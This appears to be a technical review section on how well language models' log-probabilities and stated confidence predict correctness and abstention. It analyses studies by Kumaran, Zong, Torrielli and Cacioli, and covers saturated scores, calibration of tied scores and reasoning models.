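Prompts can state rewards instead of a threshold. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 mini the rewards for answering and abstaining and added instructions that encouraged humility. The model abstained on some questions it was prone to get wrong, but it also answered fewer questions overall.

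## Comparisons of calibrated log-probabilities with stated confidence

Calibrated log-probabilities and stated confidence both help predict when a model will abstain. Kumaran compared them on the same answers in the June 2026 follow-up to the four-phase study. In models that answered without reasoning, log-probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Stated confidence predicted abstention better than correctness. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to commit to its answer. The measurements are clear evidence that the two scores differ, but weaker evidence for this explanation.

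### Answering, rating and committing in separate requests

In the first request, the model answered a multiple-choice question. Its log-probability confidence was the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling. In the second, the model was given the question and its answer, and was asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In the third, it was given the same question and answer, and was asked to choose between sending the answer to a fictitious user and abstaining. The first two requests did not mention abstention.

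The models stated their confidence on two scales. The labelled scale has ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", which Kumaran converted to numbers from 0.05 to 0.95. The numeric scale runs from 0 to 100.

Without reasoning, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered the four-option version of SimpleQA and 500 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, on scientific and technical subjects. The temperatures, fitted on separate questions to minimise ECE, ranged from 3.4 to 7.8.

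The table gives each score's AUROC for predicting correctness and for predicting abstention.

| Test and model | Log-probability, correctness | Log-probability, abstention | Labelled, correctness | Labelled, abstention | Numeric, correctness | Numeric, abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Gemma 3 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| SimpleQA, Gemma 4 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
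| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen 3 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Log-probabilities predicted correctness best in every row. Using a slightly different calculation, Kumaran reports AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 for log-probabilities and 0.53 to 0.65 for labelled confidence. Log-probabilities also had a much lower ECE, but that comparison is unfair because only the log-probabilities had been calibrated.

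The models' decisions to abstain also predicted correctness poorly. All four abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, but the difference was sometimes small. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4 withheld 16.9% of its wrong answers and 14.1% of its right ones.

### The decision–truth gap

Kumaran summarises each score by its decision–truth gap:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

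A positive gap means the score predicts the model's decision better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The next table gives the gaps for two versions of the third request. The cautious version contained much the same warnings as the prompt in the four-phase study. The neutral version left them out, which lowered GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%. The gaps can differ by a few hundredths from those implied by the first table because the calculations used slightly different sets of answers.

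| Test and model | Log-probability, cautious | Log-probability, neutral | Labelled, cautious | Labelled, neutral | Numeric, cautious | Numeric, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Gemma 3 | +0.14 | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.18 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| SimpleQA, Gemma 4 | −0.04 | +0.06 | +0.26 | +0.41 | +0.10 | +0.27 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.02 | +0.12 | +0.18 | +0.24 | +0.22 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen 3 | −0.06 | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.07 | +0.25 | +0.27 |
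| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 | +0.02 | −0.04 | +0.12 | +0.04 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.18 | +0.33 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.14 | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.17 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3 | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.14 | +0.21 |

The gap for log-probabilities averaged +0.015 over these 16 combinations of model, test and prompt, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to +0.07. The gap for stated confidence averaged +0.16 over 46 combinations, which included reasoning models.

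The average gap for log-probabilities is near zero, but the gap varies between models. With the cautious prompt on SimpleQA, it was +0.14 for Gemma 3 and +0.10 for GPT-4o, and both confidence intervals were well above zero. Kumaran's claim that log-probabilities predict abstention about as well as they predict correctness is therefore true on average but not for every model.

Labelled confidence has a larger gap than log-probabilities mostly because it is worse at predicting correctness. Averaged over the eight rows of the first table, labelled confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.71 for log-probabilities. The two were almost equal at predicting abstention, with averages of 0.74 and 0.73. Correctness therefore accounts for about nine-tenths of the difference between the two average gaps. Stated confidence predicted abstention clearly better than log-probabilities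 in only a few cases, such as Gemma 4's labelled confidence on SimpleQA and Qwen's numeric confidence on both tests.

### Gaps caused by an abstention threshold

A positive gap doesn't show that a score measures something other than correctness. Suppose a model gives 400 answers with perfectly calibrated confidence, 100 at each of four levels, and abstains when its confidence is below 0.65. The table also includes a more gradual rule.

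| Confidence | Right answers per 100 | Abstentions per 100, sharp threshold | Abstentions per 100, gradual rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 0 | 20 |

The confidence has an AUROC of 0.64 for correctness, because many answers with a confidence of 0.8 are wrong and many with a confidence of 0.5 are right. Its AUROC for abstention is 1 under the sharp threshold, since the confidence determines the decision, and 0.75 under the gradual rule. The gaps between the abstention and correctness AUROCs are 0.36 and 0.11, even though the confidence is the best possible estimate of correctness. Most of the gaps that Kumaran measured for stated confidence are no larger than 0.36.

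A gap near zero is equally ambiguous. It means abstention depends on the score about as weakly as correctness does, which could happen because the model bases its decision to abstain on something other than the score.

### The residual test

Kumaran recognises that a threshold alone can produce a gap, and compares two accounts of stated confidence $s$:

$$\text{Account 1: } s = z + e, \qquad \text{Account 2: } s = z + d.$$

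In both accounts, $z$ is the model's evidence that its answer is correct, and the model abstains when $s$ falls below a threshold. The term $e$ in Account 1 is measurement noise, while $d$ in Account 2 is a readiness to commit to an answer that is unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

The test uses the calibrated log-probability confidence $\ell$ as a substitute for $z$. A linear regression predicts stated confidence from it,

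$$s = \alpha + \beta\,\ell + r,$$

and the residual $r$ is the part of stated confidence that the regression can't explain. Kumaran argues that $r$ should predict neither outcome under Account 1, but should predict abstention and not correctness under Account 2.

| Test and model | Residual AUROC, correctness | Residual AUROC, abstention | Predictive power for abstention kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Gemma 3 | 0.502 | 0.731 | 81% |
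| SimpleQA, Gemma 4 | 0.410 | 0.768 | 91% |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 0.472 | 0.536 | 17% |
| SimpleQA, Qwen 3 | 0.424 | 0.571 | 47% |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 | 0.575 | 0.649 | 77% |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 | 0.402 | 0.639 | 50% |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.505 | 0.664 | 63% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3 | 0.525 | 0.633 | 70% |

These results are for labelled confidence. The last column compares how far the AUROC for abstention is above 0.5 before and after removing the part of that confidence explained by log-probabilities. The remaining part had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness, which fits the prediction for Account 2.

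The reverse test removed the part of log-probability confidence that labelled confidence could explain. The residual had a median AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for abstention. Each score therefore contains information about abstention that the other lacks. The two residuals differed clearly in how well they predicted correctness, but neither was significantly better at predicting abstention.

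As written, the residual test can't separate the two accounts, because noise also affects the decision in Account 1. Suppose 400 answers fall into four equal groups. The evidence gives each answer a 50% chance of being right in two groups and a 70% chance in the other two. The model's stated confidence is 0.1 too low in one group of each pair and 0.1 too high in the other, so it states 0.4 and 0.6 for the first pair and 0.6 and 0.8 for the second. It abstains below 0.5. After the regression removes the effect of the evidence, only the errors of −0.1 and +0.1 remain. These errors predict abstention (AUROC 0.83) but not correctness (AUROC 0.5), even though the model has no separate readiness to commit.

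The test does rule out a narrower version of Account 1, in which the noise arises only as the model writes its rating, because such noise couldn't affect a decision made in a separate request. The rating and the decision must therefore share something that log-probabilities don't capture and that is unrelated to correctness. It could be a readiness to commit to an answer, or the same mistaken estimate of correctness made twice. An experiment could try to separate these by mentioning the penalty for a wrong answer in the rating request. The penalty should affect how ready a model is to commit, but not its estimate of whether the answer is right.

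### Ties and temperature

The residual's weak link with correctness comes partly from how it is calculated. Labelled confidence has only ten possible values, so many answers are tied. When $\beta$ is positive, the residual $s - \alpha - \beta\ell$ ranks tied answers in the reverse order of their log-probability confidence. Answers with higher log-probabilities are more often right, so the residual's AUROC for correctness can fall below 0.5 even if stated confidence itself is not negatively related to correctness.

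Gemma 4's numeric confidence on MMLU-Pro is an extreme example because it was 100 for almost every answer. Its residual had an AUROC of 0.215 for correctness. The log-probabilities had an AUROC of 0.79, so reversing them would give 0.21, which is almost the same. Kumaran interprets residual AUROCs below 0.5 as a real reversal that counts against Account 1, but ties in stated confidence can explain them.

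Regressions that include all three scores avoid this problem. In the regressions predicting correctness, log-probabilities alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variance, while a stated score's unique share was typically about 2%. Stated confidence therefore seems to add little information about correctness on these two tests. Ties also can't explain why the residual predicts abstention, because reversing the order lowers that AUROC too.

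The fitted temperature also affects the residual, because it changes the shape of the relationship between the two scores and therefore how well a straight line fits it. Temperature barely affects the gap, which depends only on AUROCs.

In the earlier example of 400 two-option questions, suppose the model's stated confidence is 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 at the four levels of raw confidence, so that it can be calculated exactly from the log-probabilities. The residual still predicts abstention, with an AUROC of 0.64 at a temperature of 4.1 and 0.56 at a temperature of 8. The log-probabilities have an AUROC of 0.763 at both temperatures.

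Kumaran left stated confidence uncalibrated, arguing that calibration wouldn't change any results because the main analyses use AUROC. A strictly increasing calibrator would leave the gaps unchanged, but calibrating stated confidence would change the residuals and the regressions.

A curved relationship probably can't explain all the results. Gemma 4's residual on SimpleQA predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with only 0.62 for log-probabilities, so most of the residual's information must have come from something other than log-probabilities. For GPT-4o on the same test, the residual's AUROC was only 0.54, which a curved relationship could easily produce. Replacing the straight line with a flexible curve, fitted on separate questions, would show how much of each residual remains.

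### Seeing the answer again

Stated confidence has another advantage in predicting abstention. The rating and commitment requests begin with the same text, which includes the question, the options and the model's earlier answer. Because these models' activations at each token depend only on that token and the text before it, the two requests produce essentially the same activations up to the end of that answer. Any misjudgement in this shared part can affect both the rating and the decision. The log-probabilities come from the first request, before the model has answered.

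Kumaran did not measure log-probabilities in the rating or commitment request. The closest measurement was for reasoning models on SuperGPQA-hard, a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions. Kumaran took the option probabilities after the model had finished reasoning, but used a different prompt to ask for its current answer.

A fairer comparison would show the model its answer again and measure P(True), the probability it assigns to the answer being true. If the gap were as large for P(True) as for stated confidence, much of the difference between the scores would come from seeing the answer again. Asking the model to state its confidence in the same response as its original answer would also test this explanation, because the model would not be shown the answer again.

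The earlier four-phase study suggests this can't be the whole explanation. Its models abstained by choosing a fifth option, without seeing a previous answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence still improved predictions beyond calibrated log-probabilities alone, even after they calibrated stated confidence with isotonic regression.

### Gemma's activations

Kumaran also tested whether the Gemma models' activations could predict whether they would later abstain. The models read the question, the options and their own answer, with no mention of abstention. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers, then used the activations just after the answer to predict either the later decision or correctness. For Gemma 4, the best AUROC was 0.94 for the decision and about 0.66 for correctness. For Gemma 3, the figures were 0.95 and 0.64.

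Both accounts predict a difference of this kind. The model computes the decision itself, so its activations can contain nearly everything needed to predict that decision. The activations can reveal whether an answer is correct only to the extent that the model has information about its correctness. An AUROC of 0.94 therefore shows that the decision was largely predictable before the model was prompted to make it, but not that the activations represent a readiness to commit.

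Gemma 4's activations at the end of the question, before the options, predicted the decision with an AUROC of only 0.68. Kumaran takes this as evidence that the signal mostly appears after the model has committed to an answer. But the model also reads the options between these two points. A probe at the end of the options could show whether reading them or committing to an answer matters more.

The decision and correctness probes also relied on almost perpendicular directions in Gemma 4's activations. This is weak evidence that the model represents decisions and correctness separately, because random directions are usually close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

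The steering experiment used one vector based on stated confidence and another based on log-probabilities. Kumaran removed each vector's component along the other, then added what remained to Gemma 4's activations at the end of the commitment request. Steering towards low stated confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high stated confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because Gemma 4 already abstained on only about 15% of questions. Steering with the log-probability vector also changed how often the model abstained, so both directions can influence the decision. The experiment doesn't show whether the stated-confidence vector represents readiness to commit or a judgement of correctness.

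### Reasoning models

Four reasoning models took the same two tests, as well as SuperGPQA-hard and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult open-ended questions. They used only the labelled scale and saw their earlier reasoning when rating an answer and when deciding whether to commit to it. The table gives the decision–truth gaps for their stated confidence.

| Model | SimpleQA | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA-hard | Humanity's Last Exam |
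|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.041 | +0.052 | +0.154 | +0.093 |
| Qwen 3 235B | +0.155 | +0.183 | +0.266 | +0.160 |
| Kimi K2 | +0.126 | +0.179 | +0.200 | −0.078 |
| GPT-oss-120B | +0.075 | +0.186 | +0.171 | +0.245 |

Fifteen of the 16 gaps are positive, so the pattern isn't limited to models that answer without reasoning. But a model with a positive gap can still predict correctness well. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-oss-120B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.77 for correctness and 0.96 for abstention. A model that estimates correctness fairly well and abstains when the estimate is low would produce the same pattern.

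The advantage of log-probabilities in predicting correctness did not extend to reasoning models. Kumaran could calculate log-probability confidence for seven of the 16 combinations, and stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of those seven. The log-probabilities were measured near or after the end of the reasoning, when a model may already have put almost all its probability on one option.

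### Comparisons on other tests

Zong and colleagues found smaller differences between the two scores. They tested GPT-4o mini on PopQA's 14,267 open-ended factual questions and compared its stated confidence with the geometric mean probability of its answer's tokens. The two scores had a correlation of about 0.54, with nearly equal Brier scores (0.33 to 0.36) and ECEs (about 0.4). Both scores were badly overconfident, since 62% of the answers were wrong.

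They also compared stated confidence with the probability of the chosen option on 7,870 MMLU-Pro questions. GPT-4o mini reasoned step by step before answering, so this test is closer to Kumaran's tests of reasoning models than to the other tests. Stated confidence had a slightly lower Brier score in most subjects, but the ECE results were mixed.

Some of the published figures for law can't be right. For one prompt, the option probability had an ECE of 0.246 and a Brier score of 0.572, and 61% of the answers were wrong. With that ECE and error rate, the Brier score could be at most about 0.54.

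These comparisons measure the accuracy of the probabilities more than their ranking. Zong and colleagues tested ranking more directly by having Llama-3-8B answer PopQA questions and keeping the 44.7% of answers with the highest scores. Of the answers kept, 57.1% were wrong when ranked by stated confidence and 60.5% when ranked by mean token probability, a small difference but larger than the sampling error. The methods used different prompts and so produced different answers, but this doesn't explain the advantage of stated confidence, because its full set of answers was less accurate (about 30% correct, compared with 32% for the other method, calculated from the published results).

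Among the answers kept, token probability had a lower ECE (0.454) than stated confidence (0.564), although it was a worse basis for choosing which answers to keep. The token probabilities were uncalibrated, but a strictly increasing calibrator would not have changed which answers were kept. On SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, the error rates were 93.3% for stated confidence and 93.7% for token probability, too close to favour either.

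As described earlier, Luo and colleagues found the opposite in their model trained only for correctness, where selecting answers by length-normalised log-probability gave higher accuracy than selecting them by stated confidence. The advantage Kumaran found for log-probabilities on multiple-choice questions therefore doesn't reliably extend to open-ended ones. One likely reason is that the predictability of the wording affects an open-ended answer's mean token probability much more than it affects the probability of a multiple-choice option.

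Zong and colleagues also compared these thresholds with the models' own decisions about whether to answer. In their I-CALM prompt, they announced rewards, encouraged humility and asked for a stated confidence. On PopQA, Llama answered 44.7% of the questions and got 51.5% of those wrong, a lower error rate than with a threshold on either score. GPT-5 mini got 35.5% of its answers wrong, compared with 32.3% for a threshold on its stated confidence at the same coverage.

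## Confidence scores stuck at the maximum

When nearly all of a model's answers have the same confidence score, the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones. In the comparison of log-probabilities with stated confidence, Kumaran asked Gemma 4 31B to rate its MMLU-Pro answers from 0 to 100, and 292 of the 296 valid ratings were 100. Their AUROC for correctness was therefore close to 0.5. Kumaran left this case out of the main tests of numeric confidence but kept it in the residual analysis.

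Whether Gemma gave a valid rating predicted correctness better than the rating itself. Its accuracy was 60.0% on the 296 questions with a valid rating and 49.4% on all 500, so it was about 34% on the other 204. Predicting correctness only from whether a rating was valid would give an AUROC of about 0.63.

### Other documented cases

The most extreme case comes from *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026). An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's internal activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary text. The researchers tested four oracles on target models that had each learned to give hints about one secret word without writing it. The oracle received the target's activations and had to name the word. Each oracle gave 6,000 answers, one for every combination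 of 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target and three wordings of the question.

The target's activations enter the oracle by addition:

$$\tilde{r}_k = r_k + s\,\lVert r_k \rVert\,\frac{h_k}{\lVert h_k \rVert}.$$

Here $h_k$ is the target's activation at one of the last ten tokens of its prompt, $r_k$ is the oracle's own activation at a matching placeholder token, and $s$ is the strength, normally 1. The oracle therefore receives the direction of the target's activation but not its size.

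After each answer, the researchers asked the oracle in a second message how confident it was on a scale from 0 to 100. Gemma-2-9B answered 100 essentially every time, although only 21.7% of its answers were right. Its ECE was 0.783 and its AUROC was 0.500. In one example where the secret word was "blue", another oracle, Qwen3.6-27B, gave 100% confidence for both a right and a wrong answer. When the researchers sampled 20 answers in each case, agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

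Small chat models show a similar pattern. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and asked for a confidence percentage after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the confidence ratings were 95 or higher, and the share for individual models ranged from 72.4% to 96.8%. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683.

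Cacioli describes two of these models' confidence as constant, but the evidence shows only that it never went below 50. A model that alternates between 95 and 100 would count as fully saturated by the study's measure but could still rank its answers. The rare lower percentages were also informative. Stated confidence, averaged over the seven models, had a 0.50 correlation with how easy each question was.

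In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B most often stated 95, and the Llama 4 models most often stated 90. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values covered at least 78% of its answers, but AUROC remained relatively high. Larger models vary their ratings more.

A score can also get stuck below the maximum. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), Qwen2-VL gave a confidence of about 0.90 for almost every food photograph it classified. The study used only one confidence prompt per model, so the prompt's wording may have caused some of this repetition.

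### How ties limit AUROC and abstention

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 answers are right and that 980 answers have a confidence of 100. The ranking is best if the other 20 are all wrong. Each right answer then scores higher than those 20 wrong answers and ties with the other 580, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{20 + 580/2}{600} = 0.517.$$

Withholding the 20 answers raises accuracy from 40% to 40.8%. The only stricter threshold withholds everything.

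The limit depends mainly on how many wrong answers are at the maximum. If a share $r$ of the right answers and a share $w$ of the wrong ones are there, then

$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - w\Big(1 - \frac{r}{2}\Big).$$

In the example, $r = 1$ and $w = 580/600$, which again gives 0.517. But Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68.4% of its answers, and a model with 80% accuracy could do the same and still have an AUROC of 1 if all those answers were right. A high share of answers at the maximum is therefore harmful only if many of them are wrong.

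Ties can also distort a plot of accuracy against coverage. To keep half of the 1,000 answers, a program has to choose among 980 tied ones. If it takes them in file order and the file starts with easy questions, the score will appear useful for selecting correct answers. Torrielli and colleagues put tied answers in random order, which flattens the curve for the written number.

### Calibrating a constant score

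Temperature scaling can lower a confidence score of exactly 1 only if the software first replaces it with a slightly smaller number, as in the MedQA test by Luo and colleagues.

Torrielli and colleagues applied four calibrators to every confidence score in their study. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. In the random split, they fitted the calibrators on half the samples and tested them on the other half. In the split by word, they fitted them on ten secret words and tested them on the other ten. The agreement score is the share of 20 sampled answers that name the most common word. For forced choice, the oracle scores each of the 20 possible words, and the confidence is the highest resulting probability.

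| Score | AUROC | ECE, raw | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Beta | Isotonic, split by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | 0.500 | 0.789 | 0.455 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.139 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.666 | 0.046 | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.027 | 0.100 |
| Agreement of 20 samples | 0.748 | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.096 |
| Forced choice | 0.922 | 0.092 | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.093 |

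After isotonic regression on the random split, the useless written number had the lowest ECE in the study, 0.013, slightly below that of forced choice. Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration all replace a constant score with the average accuracy of the answers used for fitting, so the low ECE shows only that the two random halves had almost the same accuracy. When the written number was tested on the split by word, its ECE rose to 0.139, because accuracy was about 29% on the ten fitting words and 15% on the ten test words. The other scores were also less well calibrated on new words, but they still ranked the answers.

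Isotonic regression would do the same to the 1,000 answers in the earlier example, giving the 980 tied answers a confidence of 0.408 and the other 20 a confidence of 0. ECE would be zero, while AUROC would stay at 0.517.

The ECE of 0.455 after temperature scaling probably reflects a software limit on the temperature. Only 21.1% of the test answers in the random split were right, so the scaled confidence must have been about 0.666. It was also about 0.666 in the split by word, where accuracy was 14.8%. When accuracy is below 50%, the best temperature for a constant score is infinite, which would lower the confidence to 0.5 and the ECE on the random split to 0.289. Replacing a score of 1 with $1 - 10^{-6}$ and capping the temperature at 20 would give a confidence of 0.666.

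Calibrating a constant score can still improve the decision to answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, the threshold for answering is 0.75. In the example of 1,000 answers, a system that uses the raw scores gives the 980 tied answers and scores $400 - 3 \times 580 = -1340$ points. Isotonic regression lowers their confidence to 0.408, which is below the threshold, so the system withholds everything and scores zero. Calibration shows that the model's answers aren't reliable enough to use, but it can't separate the 400 correct answers from the wrong ones.

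### Probabilities close to 1

Confidences computed from log-probabilities can look tied at the maximum and still differ, whereas two stated confidences of 100 are identical. Suppose a model answers two questions with two options each, and the chosen option's logit is 20 higher than the alternative's on the first question and 25 higher on the second. Both confidences are 1.00000000 to eight decimal places. Temperature scaling with $T = 4$ reduces the leads to 5 and 6.25, and the confidences become 0.9933 and 0.9981.

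Rounding can erase the difference before calibration, as single precision would in this example. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, every probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. Logging log-probabilities to four decimal places rounds every value between −0.00005 and 0 to 0, so all answers with a probability above 0.99995 get the same score.

The safest approach is to save the logits and calculate the log-odds directly. If $z_c$ is the logit of the chosen option, then

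$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = z_c - \ln\sum_{j \ne c} e^{z_j}.$$

This formula avoids storing a probability near 1, but it doesn't help if the logits are too coarse or the interface returns only rounded log-probabilities.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model usually reaches its conclusion before it writes the final answer, so the answer token often just repeats what the reasoning already says. Its probability can then be close to 1 even if the reasoning is wrong. The probability that the model gives answer $a$ to question $x$ is

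$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, t),$$

where $t$ stands for each reasoning text the model might write. If 60% of these texts lead to option C and 40% to option B, the model's overall probability of answering C is about 0.6. But after one text that concludes with C, the probability of the token "C" is nearly 1.

Kumaran tried to avoid scores stuck at the maximum by measuring the probabilities shortly before the end of the reasoning. For SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, Kumaran cut the reasoning text at 95% of its length, sent it back to the model in a separate request and asked for its current answer. The confidence score was the temperature-scaled probability that the model assigned to its final answer at that point.

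The 95% checkpoint came too early on SuperGPQA-hard, because Gemini 3 Flash often hadn't settled on an option. Kumaran reports saturation of about 9% at that point and 71% after the reasoning ended. AUROC for correctness was about 0.52 at the earlier point and 0.58 at the later one, so Kumaran used the later one. The earlier score was less saturated but no more useful, since its probabilities partly reflected unfinished reasoning.

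The meaning of the 9% is unclear. Kumaran describes saturation as the average probability of the most likely option. This average can't be below 10%, because there are at most ten options and their probabilities sum to 1. The figure may be the share of answers with a probability near 1, or the calculation may have omitted the rescaling over the options.

The table gives the AUROC for correctness in every case where log-probabilities were available.

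| Model and test | Where log-probabilities were measured | Log-probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, SimpleQA | 95% of the reasoning | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MMLU-Pro | 95% of the reasoning | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, SuperGPQA-hard | After the reasoning | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | Open-ended answer | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | 95% of the reasoning | 0.56 | 0.54 |
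| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 95% of the reasoning | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SuperGPQA-hard | After the reasoning | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Without reasoning, Qwen's log-probabilities had an AUROC of 0.73 on SimpleQA and 0.71 on MMLU-Pro. The large drop with reasoning fits the idea that a single answer token misses most of a reasoning model's uncertainty. But reasoning also changes which questions the model gets wrong, so saturation may not explain the whole drop.

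Scores crowded near 1 can also make a regression's results misleading. For Gemini on MMLU-Pro, log-probabilities added only 0.3% of the explained variance in correctness once the regression included stated confidence. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence already contained nearly all the information in the log-probabilities. But log-probabilities ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.68 for stated confidence, so they probably contained information that stated confidence lacked. The regression may not have detected this information because the scores were too close together. Repeating the regression with log-odds would test this.

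Kumaran suggests that measures covering the whole reasoning text may work better, but gives no results for them and notes that researchers haven't agreed on one. A simple one is the length of the reasoning. In a distilled DeepSeek model, Cacioli found that longer reasoning correlated with lower stated confidence (−0.41, or −0.36 after controlling for the question's difficulty). This doesn't show whether length predicts correctness. Another approach, based on the formula above, is to sample several reasoning texts and count how often each answer appears.

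### Scoring every confidence label

A model that always writes "very high" may still assign different probabilities to that label. Torrielli and colleagues offered the oracle five labels, from "very low" to "very high", and calculated the probability of each instead of letting the oracle write one. They then gave the labels values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and took the average weighted by probability:

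$$s = \sum_{l} v_l\,p_l.$$

Suppose the oracle gives "very high" a probability of 0.95 on one question and 0.55 on another, with the rest on "low". It would write "very high" both times, but the scores are 0.87 and 0.63.

The table compares the AUROC of this score and the alternatives on all four oracles. The temperatures shown are sampling temperatures, which control how random the generated answers are.

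| Score | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | 0.516 | 0.404 | 0.500 | 0.531 |
| Average over label probabilities | 0.819 | 0.819 | 0.671 | 0.821 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.840 | 0.835 | 0.666 | 0.905 |
| Agreement of 20 samples, temperature 0.3 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.617 | 0.743 |
| Agreement of 20 samples, temperature 1 | 0.829 | 0.851 | 0.724 | 0.887 |
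| Forced choice | 0.940 | 0.936 | 0.922 | 0.959 |

Label probabilities did much better than the written number on every oracle because the probabilities of the less likely labels carried useful information. Having the oracle write one of the five labels would not have explained the improvement, since "very high" was the most likely label on nearly every sample and the written label would have been almost constant too.

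Torrielli and colleagues also tried using only the probability of "very high" as the confidence score. On Qwen3.6-27B, this score had a lower ECE than the average over labels (0.069 compared with 0.329) but a lower AUROC (0.778 compared with 0.819). If answers marked correct or incorrect are available for calibration, the average is the better choice because a calibrator can correct its scale.

Forced choice separated right from wrong answers best, and it also changed the answers, raising accuracy on Gemma-2-9B from 21.7% to 59.0%. In free text, the oracle often wrote a generic word such as "secret" or "password", and restricting it to the 20 candidates prevented this. Forced choice requires a list of possible answers, which many open-ended questions don't have. Both forced choice and label scoring need token probabilities, so they can't be used with most leading hosted models.

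### Written labels instead of numbers

You can ask a model to write a confidence label instead of a number without access to its probabilities, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In Kumaran's comparison, labels gave Gemma 4 a more useful score on MMLU-Pro, while for Qwen 3 without reasoning, numbers predicted correctness better on both tests.

In Cacioli's tests, asking models for a confidence label instead of a number lowered their accuracy. Five of the seven models scored below 5% when the prompt asked for one of ten confidence classes, although models had scored 59% to 76% with the numeric prompt. The other two gave usable replies to only 31% and 14% of the questions. The abstract gives the number of models below 5% as six, but the detailed results show five.

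The prompt is a likely cause of the low accuracy. It instructed the models to rate "the answer above" without reasoning or explanation, but they hadn't answered yet. Kumaran used the same wording in a separate request that included the model's earlier answer. The low accuracy is therefore weak evidence against labels in general, but it shows that asking for confidence can interfere with the answer.

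### Repeated sampling

Agreement among repeated samples also provides a confidence score without token probabilities, but this score can get stuck at the maximum too. At a low sampling temperature, a model tends to give the same answer every time, whether right or wrong. On Gemma-2-9B, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 increased the AUROC of agreement from 0.617 to 0.748 and lowered its ECE from 0.613 to 0.054.

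The sampling temperature with the lowest ECE ranged from 1 to 2 across the four oracles. Torrielli and colleagues chose a temperature by matching average agreement to accuracy on a few labelled secret words, and five words gave close to the best results. Ten samples gave most of the benefit of 20. With more labelled data, the calibrated probability of the answer was about as good and required only one generation.

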